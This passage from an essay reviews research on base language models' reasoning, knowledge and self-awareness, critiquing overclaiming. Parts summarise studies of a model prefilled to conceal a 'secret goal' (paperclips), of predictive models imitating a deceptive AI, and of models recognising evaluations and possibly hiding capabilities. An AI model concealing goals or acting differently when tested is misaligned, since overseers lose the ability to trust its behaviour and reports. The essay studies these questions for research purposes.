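Another weakness of pass@k as a measure of what a base model can do is that it needs an answer key to pick out the one good solution among hundreds. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried using the base model's own probabilities instead. Their method, power sampling, chooses whole solutions in proportion to their probability raised to a power, usually 4, which favours likely solutions much more strongly than ordinary sampling does.

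Raising the probabilities of complete solutions to a power differs from favouring the likelier token more strongly at each step. Suppose one opening leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to two solutions with probability 0.3 each. Ordinary sampling picks the second opening 60 percent of the time. Raising the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power increases this to 84 percent. Raising the probabilities of the complete solutions to the fourth power makes the first opening more likely, and it is then picked 61 percent of the time.

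Nobody can list every possible solution, so the software writes part of one, goes back to a random point and rewrites the rest. It then keeps the old or the new version, with a preference for the likelier one, and repeats this many times. The procedure generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These were the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

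| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling from the base model | 49.6% |
| More decisive choice at each token | 69.0% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% |

Power sampling performs nearly as well as reinforcement learning without changing the weights, but favoring likely tokens more strongly at each step achieves most of the same gain over ordinary sampling. One of the three models Karan and Du call base models, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, had been post-trained. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster way to sample from the same distribution, and this method did at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

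### Knowing when to check

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or changing approach. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write that kind of sentence. Then they had the base model solve problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add to the base model's activations.

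For four models trained only with reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76 percent of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models, though it changed only 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. On GSM8K, it raised the 32-billion-weight base model's accuracy from 69.5 to 95.5 percent, compared with 97.2 percent for the reasoning model. Steering with random vectors made the base model worse. For four models trained on a stronger model's solutions (distillation), steering closed only 11 percent of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. Yue and colleagues had also found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts the models were given.

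The low figure for distilled models may partly reflect the limits of the method, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge. The title also understates the difference between "how" and "when". Noticing when a calculation needs checking is a large part of mathematical reasoning, and in this experiment that judgement came from the reasoning model.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested several of these explanations on the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which they trained with reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, which are harder than those in MATH500, power sampling brought no consistent gain over always taking the most likely token. It did help on MATH500, but for three pairs of models it recovered only 18 to 27 percent of the gain from training. Their base model's token probabilities were already fairly concentrated, which helps explain why they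 found a smaller benefit than Karan and Du.

Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model worked much better:

| Method | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever their top choices differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens made up only about 4 percent of the text but recovered about 90 percent of the gain. Even so few tokens can redirect a whole solution, and the responses became nearly twice as long. Over 256 attempts, the base and trained models solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6 and 61.4 percent, while the combination solved 67.5 percent. The combination's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be chance.

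Two other 2026 papers give evidence against the older view that reinforcement learning never adds anything. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) partly supports that view. A 1.5-billion-weight base model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong that it got right after training, but the base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. However, longer training also modestly improved reasoning itself. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end.

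Reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen on a problem that the model never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by having a teacher give a little help on problems just out of reach, which raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information over many steps, and the trained model did better in two attempts than the starting model did in sixteen. But the starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, was already post-trained, and sixteen attempts are too few to rule out that it would overtake the trained model if given more, as happened in Yue and colleagues' study.

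The evidence suggests that base models can write valid solutions to many hard problems, but not reliably. Reinforcement learning mostly makes those solutions more frequent, though with enough training or outside help it can also add new abilities. In recent base models such as Olmo 3, some of the ability to solve these problems may have come from midtraining.

### What deserves the credit for an answer?

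If a base model continues a maths teacher's worked solution to the basketball problem and reaches 17, the teacher in the text has worked out the answer, and in some sense the model has too.

We can test how much the written steps contributed to the answer by changing them. If we replace 43 with 53 in the solution and the model then answers 27, it used the written number, so the network and the text produced the answer together. If it still answers 17, it may have corrected for the mistake, or it may have computed the answer without the written step and included the step only because solutions usually contain one.

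In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should treat internal states, rather than the written text, as the main place where reasoning happens. Written reasoning often gives an incomplete or false account of what determined the answer. In some reasoning models, researchers can also predict from the activations whether an answer will be right before the model writes it. Wang accepts that the text matters more in tasks where the answer has to depend on it, such as long calculations in which the model has to read its earlier results from the text.

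In some of these experiments, "the base model figured it out" also leaves out help from other parts of the system. In the nudging experiments, the small model started the step-by-step approach, and in power sampling, a separate program discarded many of the base model's drafts.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating step-by-step reasoning can be a way of reasoning, even for a system that doesn't understand anything in the demanding philosophical sense. The argument is persuasive when the steps are valid and work on new problems. A child who learns long division by copying a teacher is dividing once the method gives the right results for new numbers.

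### The style of an argument without its validity

A network can learn how solutions are worded long before it can calculate the answers correctly, and the training loss helps explain why. In a 60-token solution, most tokens are words and symbols that are fairly predictable from the text so far. Suppose the result of the main calculation is a single token. A network that gives this token a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9 has an extra loss of 2.2 on that token. Training therefore still favours the right number, but the error adds less than 0.04 to the network's average loss over the solution.

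Fei and colleagues give an example from Llama 2 70B. Doxa eats one slice of an apple, her sister eats one more than she does, and her brother eats one more than the sister. The base model wrote "1 + 1 + 1 = 3 slices of apple". This looks like a solution and the addition is correct, but the model used "one" where the problem says "one more than", and the correct total is six. The mistake also becomes input for later passes. After "1 + 1 + 1 =", the obvious continuation is 3, and a good predictor may assign a higher probability to further mistakes by a writer who has already made one.

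Phrases that suggest careful thought can also fail to improve a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when they forced the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule, its accuracy fell from 10 to 4.5 percent. Under another rule, they inserted the word whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. All 282 solutions with six or more of these insertions were wrong.

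In one successful solution, the base model added 404 and 405 to get 809. The trained model then added the word "Wait", and the text went on to check for double counting. Most of the trained model's tokens in such solutions were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2 percent were openings or pauses like "Alright" and "Wait".

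## Which claims about what base models know or infer go too far?

In a well-known riddle, a father and son are in a car crash. The father dies, and the surgeon who sees the boy at the hospital says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother, which people miss if they assume surgeons are men. A chatbot that gives this answer seems to have noticed the assumption and rejected it.

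An altered version of the riddle states that the surgeon is the boy's father. Chatbots have often still answered that the surgeon is his mother, sometimes even after noting the change in wording. These were post-trained models, but the habit probably comes from pretraining, because web pages that begin like this riddle nearly always end with that answer. Changing one premise showed that the answer was a learned reflex rather than a judgment about surgeons.

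People make much larger claims about base models, often without a test of this kind. Four questions help to assess them:

- How many steps would the model have to take?
- Would the conclusion improve its predictions often enough for training to produce it?
- Could a surface association, like the one between the riddle and "mother", give the same output?
- What experiment would tell the difference?

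### Knowledge that lacks only "handles"

*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, an online essay about better ways to train language models, claims, "Base models know a lot about the world!" It adds that they "merely lack the 'handles'" to tell us what they know in a convenient form. It proposes labeling training documents with their author, date and topic, and training the model on queries such as "infer the date". A user could then set the date directly, instead of writing a document header and guessing how the model will interpret it.

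The claim that base models know things is well supported for facts that many documents state. Recalling such a fact takes one step and lowers the training loss each time the fact comes up. The GPT-4 base model did as well on multiple-choice exams as its post-trained version, and Llama 2 70B showed much of its ability at school maths when a much smaller model supplied a few words.

"Merely" goes too far, though, because it suggests that the right query could bring out anything that follows from the training data, even conclusions the model never formed in training. Models that learned who shared a birth year with ReverentDawn couldn't give ReverentDawn's own birth year, and models that learned a fact in one direction usually couldn't produce it in the other.

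Training a base model to report what it knows might also add knowledge. Thousands of examples that pair a text with its date would teach the model about dates, so its success afterwards wouldn't show that it could already date texts. To separate the two, researchers could vary the number of labelled examples and test the model on decades that the examples left out. If a few dozen examples were enough for it to date those texts well, the base model probably had most of the information already.

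The essay itself describes how a model could learn a surface association. If most of the documents with author labels are academic papers, naming any author may make the model write in an academic style. The essay also accepts that language models may turn out to be "a big bag of heuristics", which fits poorly with the idea that they already have the knowledge and only need to be made to express it.

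### Knowing that the Assistant is an AI

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4, "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" They also wrote the start of its reasoning, which said that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan not to mention them. An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a stock example in discussions of AI risk. They find it very implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think it likely that the underlying network, "which knows that the Assistant is an AI", chose a secret goal that would suit an AI character.

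They are probably right about where the paperclips came from. But the question contains the words "other AI assistants", so the network did not need to infer that the Assistant was an AI. Associating "AI" and "secret goal" with "paperclips" takes only one step, and would help to predict many web pages. Opus 4 is a post-trained model, but a base model could easily have learned the same association.

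If the network knew in a fuller sense that the Assistant was an AI, this knowledge would affect its predictions wherever it was relevant. Marks and colleagues give examples where it apparently didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar with phrases like "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order itself, wearing a blazer and tie. They attribute such cases to the network drawing on human characters when it predicts the Assistant's words. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that the fact that the Assistant is an AI had little influence on those answers.

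Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about base models in *The Assistant Axis*. They had post-trained models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. To get a direction for being like the Assistant, they subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the models' ordinary replies. In pretrained models, the same direction mainly promoted helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, and inhibited spiritual ones. Before post-training, then, the closest match to the Assistant seems to be a helpful professional. A base model could still represent "this character is an AI" elsewhere in its activations.

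Researchers could test the association by replacing "AI assistants" with "estate agents" in the question and measuring how far the probability of "making paperclips" falls. To test for knowledge, they could state once that a character is an AI and then, many pages later, have somebody ask what the character ate for breakfast or where it went to school. A model that used the fact consistently would change its predictions for all such questions.

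### Filling in an unfinished character

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in the essay *the void* that developers started with a very thin description of the assistant and that the models filled in the rest, partly from what people write about language models. *llms roleplay characters*, a forum post that recommends the essay, retells this as a story in which the base model has to work out what the character is like.

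Filling gaps in a character's description can be much simpler than working out the character. If a prompt describes an assistant as polite and helpful, the model can predict likely next words from how tutors, advice columnists, customer service staff and fictional robots talk in its training data. To work out the character, the model would have to notice what the description leaves open, consider what kind of being would talk like this, settle on an answer and keep to it.

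Lu and colleagues provide some support for this simpler account. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the responses that its post-trained version had written in the various roles. The roles differed in nearly the same main ways in both models' activations, so pretraining probably supplied most of the distinctions between characters. But because the post-trained model wrote all of the text, the comparison can't show which character the base model would have produced from a thin description.

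Pretraining also does little to push a model toward a single character early in a text. If a description fits a tutor and a robot equally well, the model gets the lowest loss by giving some probability to both. If sampling then happens to produce "I taught maths for ten years", that sentence becomes part of the input and makes a tutor much more likely in everything that follows. Someone who reads the finished conversation will see a consistent character and may think the model had decided on it from the start, when it actually came from random sampling.

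Researchers could test whether a base model has inferred a single character from a description by sampling a thousand continuations of the same opening. If it has, the continuations should mostly agree about the character's past and opinions. Otherwise, they should differ from one another, though each should be fairly consistent with itself.

The most interesting part of nostalgebraist's argument is the prediction that what people write about chatbots will affect how later assistants behave. This could be true even if base models don't reason from clues. To test it, somebody could pretrain two small models on the same data, but leave every document about chatbots out of one model's data. They could then give both models the same short description of an assistant and compare how the assistants behave.

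### A text from 2030

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explores how to get useful research out of a very capable model by having it predict documents that don't exist yet, such as a post about AI safety from a research forum in 2030 or 2050. If the model could really predict the future, it would have "to infer a plausible world trajectory leading to this observation" and to estimate who wrote the post. If the post contains a complete solution to a problem that people are unlikely to solve by then, the most likely author may be a deceptive AI, and the model might write what such an AI would write.

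This takes many steps in sequence. The model has to detect that the date is later than its training data and assess whether the document is genuine, fictional or mislabelled. It then has to estimate what happens in the years between, infer who would be writing in that world, and produce text to match. The strongest post-trained models can manage perhaps four or five lookups without writing them out when the question specifies what to look up, but here the prompt lists none of the steps.

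Training does little to prepare the model for this task. The data can't include documents from 2030, so forecasting that year correctly has never lowered the loss. The date appears instead in science fiction, forecasts, government targets and typing errors. A model could produce a convincing article from the future just by associating "2030" directly with these kinds of text.

Hubinger and colleagues take a similar view. Their best guess is that existing models mostly write what somebody in the present would write, even when the prompt gives a later date. They informally tested text-davinci-002, an early post-trained model from OpenAI, by asking it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date.

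That could mean the model treated text from the future as fiction, which Hubinger and colleagues weakly believe. The rest of the pattern doesn't look much like reasoning about dates. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when the date was 2100. It also accepted a report of the Democrats' success in the midterms when the date was a year without midterms, and a story about snow in New York in July.

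In another case, text-davinci-002 wrote a bland article on the future of AI that ended with a line attributing it to an AI writer. When the author line came before the article, the model filled in "Sophia" instead. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have used the quality of its own text as evidence about the author. They also mention that author lines at the end may be more common in articles by AI, so the model may have relied on a surface association. Post-training may also have made the model more likely to call itself an AI.

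A better experiment would use a base model whose training data ends on a known date. Researchers could take real articles from two years after that date, write versions in which the main events are false, and test whether putting the correct date at the top raises the probability of the true versions relative to the false ones. They could also add an invented event to the prompt, such as the release of a cheap new battery in 2027. If the model estimates how events lead up to 2030, the battery should change the prices, jobs and laws in its article for that year, as well as the mentions of batteries.

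### Do the dates and the texts agree?

*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* also uses the example of news from 2030, and suggests a way to check what a model is doing. The model can estimate a date from a text, and it can produce a text for a date. By Bayes' rule, the two should fit together:

P(date | text) = P(text | date) × P(date) / Σ P(text | d) × P(d),

where the sum runs over all the possible dates *d*. Suppose that an article describes delivery robots in a city centre, and that only three dates are possible. With invented numbers, the calculation is:

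| Date | Probability before reading the text | Relative probability of the text, given the date | Product | Probability after reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 15% |
| 2020 | 0.54 | 4 | 2.16 | 72% |
| 2030 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.40 | 13% |

If the model reads the article without a date and gives 2030 a probability of about 13 percent, its two abilities are consistent. If it gives 60 percent, what it writes for 2030 and what it recognises as coming from 2030 rest on different associations. The essay proposes penalising such inconsistencies during training, but researchers could also measure them in an existing base model.

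A model can pass the check without recovering the exact date. An article that mentions only that it is Saturday fits thousands of dates, and a coherent model would spread its probability over them. It also shouldn't always date its own 2030 articles to 2030, because so few documents come from that year.

The closest experiment so far is by Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*. They tested only pretrained models, with up to 14 billion weights. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers measured how much more probable this sentence was for a fan of Austen than for a fan of Shakespeare. Then they measured how much the sentence shifted the model's odds from Shakespeare to Austen. On a logarithmic scale,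 a perfectly coherent model would give the same number both times. They made 6,460 comparisons of this kind for each model:

| Model | Correlation between expected and actual shifts | Actual shift for each unit expected | Shifts in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

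Coherence generally improved with model size, but every model shifted its probabilities too little. Evidence that should have made Austen ten times as likely relative to Shakespeare made her only about three times as likely in the Qwen model. Imran and colleagues don't know why, but suspect it is related to how improbable the evidence sentences were.

These results are some evidence that base models have roughly consistent estimates of simple things. They are much weaker evidence of reasoning, because "social observers" and "Austen" may simply make each other more likely. A model could pass the test for 2030 in the same way, if the date makes flying cars a more likely topic and vice versa. So passing the test can't show that a model has thought about the future, though failing it can show that the model has no single estimate behind its answers.

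A base model that fails may not have done anything wrong. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that pretrained models are generally "arational", because the only standard that applies to their internal states is how well they learn the training data. If documents dated 2030 contradict one another, a good predictor will reproduce the contradictions. This is a good reason not to call the model irrational, but it also makes it harder to say that the model believes anything in particular about 2030.

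### Recognising training or a test

Owain Evans and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset to measure what language models can tell about themselves and their circumstances. It has about 12,000 questions in 17 tasks. Some ask for facts about the model, and others ask it to tell its own writing from a human's or to identify whether a prompt comes from training or a test. In an interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans says that base models generally did much worse than post-trained ones, though the original GPT-4 base model beat chance on quite a few tasks.

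The model's longer answers surprised Evans more. The researchers asked it to describe itself and its situation in detail, in a prompt that didn't mention AI. Evans had expected it to answer as a person, perhaps a programmer in Chicago. Some answers did, but 15 of the 20 discussed AI. In some of these the model called itself a neural network or an AI, and in others it seemed to be a human with a lot to say about AI, or it began to write code. Evans describes the answers as very incoherent.

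Evans doubts that the model knew what it was in any deep sense. The questions asked how it had got into its current situation and whether there had been different stages, which people are more likely to ask an AI than another person. On this explanation, the model needed only one inference, from the odd questions to the kind of document that contains them. Evans still finds this impressive, because he thinks the training data, which ended in 2021, contained very few conversations between people and AI. Newer training data contains far more, so a recent base model could give such answers more often without knowing any more about itself.

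Twenty answers are hard to interpret without a comparison. Researchers would need to know how often the model brings up AI after equally strange questions that suit some other speaker, such as a new prisoner or an actor in rehearsal. A model can also mention AI without recognising that it is being tested. Claude 3 Opus, the model that guessed it was part of a research study, had been through post-training.

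Every text that a base model sees in pretraining is a training text, so "I am in training" is always true and can't help the model predict one document better than another. Recognising the format of a test does help, because a question with four lettered options is often followed by "Answer:" and a single letter. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so we should expect base models to be good at detecting what tests look like, whether or not they represent what tests are for.

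Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied activations in the two Olmo 3 base models. They averaged the differences in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said "You are talking to a real user:" and the other said "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At some layers, the resulting direction already separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty test, and it did so better after supervised fine-tuning. At other layers, it did worse than chance. The users' messages and the test questions also differ in style and subject, so the direction may reflect those differences.

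The models' outputs gave little sign of recognition. Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 responses to the honesty test at each stage of training and had GPT-5.4 judge whether they showed awareness of a test. For the larger Olmo 3, the results were:

| Stage | No sign | Weak or ambiguous sign | Explicit mention or change of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.10% | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.63% | 3.30% | 0.07% |
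| After preference tuning | 96.17% | 3.70% | 0.13% |
| Reasoning version | 93.90% | 5.97% | 0.13% |

Post-training added only weak signs. The base model had the most responses in the right-hand column, about 16 out of 3,000. In some of these, it may have continued a question as a document about testing language models, which base models are prone to do. At every stage, the internal signal for a prompt also poorly predicted whether the response would mention a test.

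Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tried to separate the format of a test from its purpose. They first had 37 open models, including base models, sort conversations into tests and ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.71 and humans scored 0.82. Post-training mattered more than size. It raised Gemma 2 9B's score by 0.17 to 0.68 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.15 to 0.64, so both base versions were close to guessing.

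They then used prompts that combined each format with each purpose, such as a real user's request laid out like an exam question. The post-trained Gemma and Llama models fell to 0.51 and 0.49, because they called almost everything in exam format a test. Four base models scored between 0.50 and 0.53. A base model may not treat such a prompt as a question, so its activations may contain information that these scores miss. But the scores don't support the claim that base models recognise a test by its purpose.

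### Is "knows" harmless shorthand?

Marks and colleagues would probably reply that they meant nothing deep by "knows", since they are wary of ascribing beliefs to the network rather than to its characters. nostalgebraist could say that "filling in" a character describes the result and not how the network produces it. People often talk this way about simpler machines. They say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold without meaning that it has thoughts.

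That works for the thermostat because everyone knows how little it can do. People don't agree on what base models can do, so listeners can't tell how much of the ordinary meaning to leave out. The shorthand is harmless in "the model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia", because most of what people would infer from it is true. But "the model knows that it is being tested" can mislead people into expecting the model to behave differently in tests and to hide what it can do. The evidence from Olmo 3 is only that its activations differ between two sets of prompts.

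Hubinger and colleagues can fairly defend their remark about world trajectories on different grounds, since it concerns future models and begins with an "if". But they also write that current language models are "plausibly well-described" as predictive models of the world, which invites readers to apply the whole account to the models they already use. Future base models may well take more unwritten steps, particularly if looped layers become common, but training would still have to make those steps useful for prediction.

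A plainer sentence usually keeps everything the evidence supports. The claim about paperclips could read: "The prompt mentioned AI assistants and a secret goal, and the network completed it with a goal that often appears in writing about dangerous AI." This preserves Marks and colleagues' point that the goal came from pretraining.

The popular version of nostalgebraist's claim, that the base model had to work out who the assistant was, could be reworded as "The description contained few details about the assistant, and the model's replies added traits that were common in similar texts."
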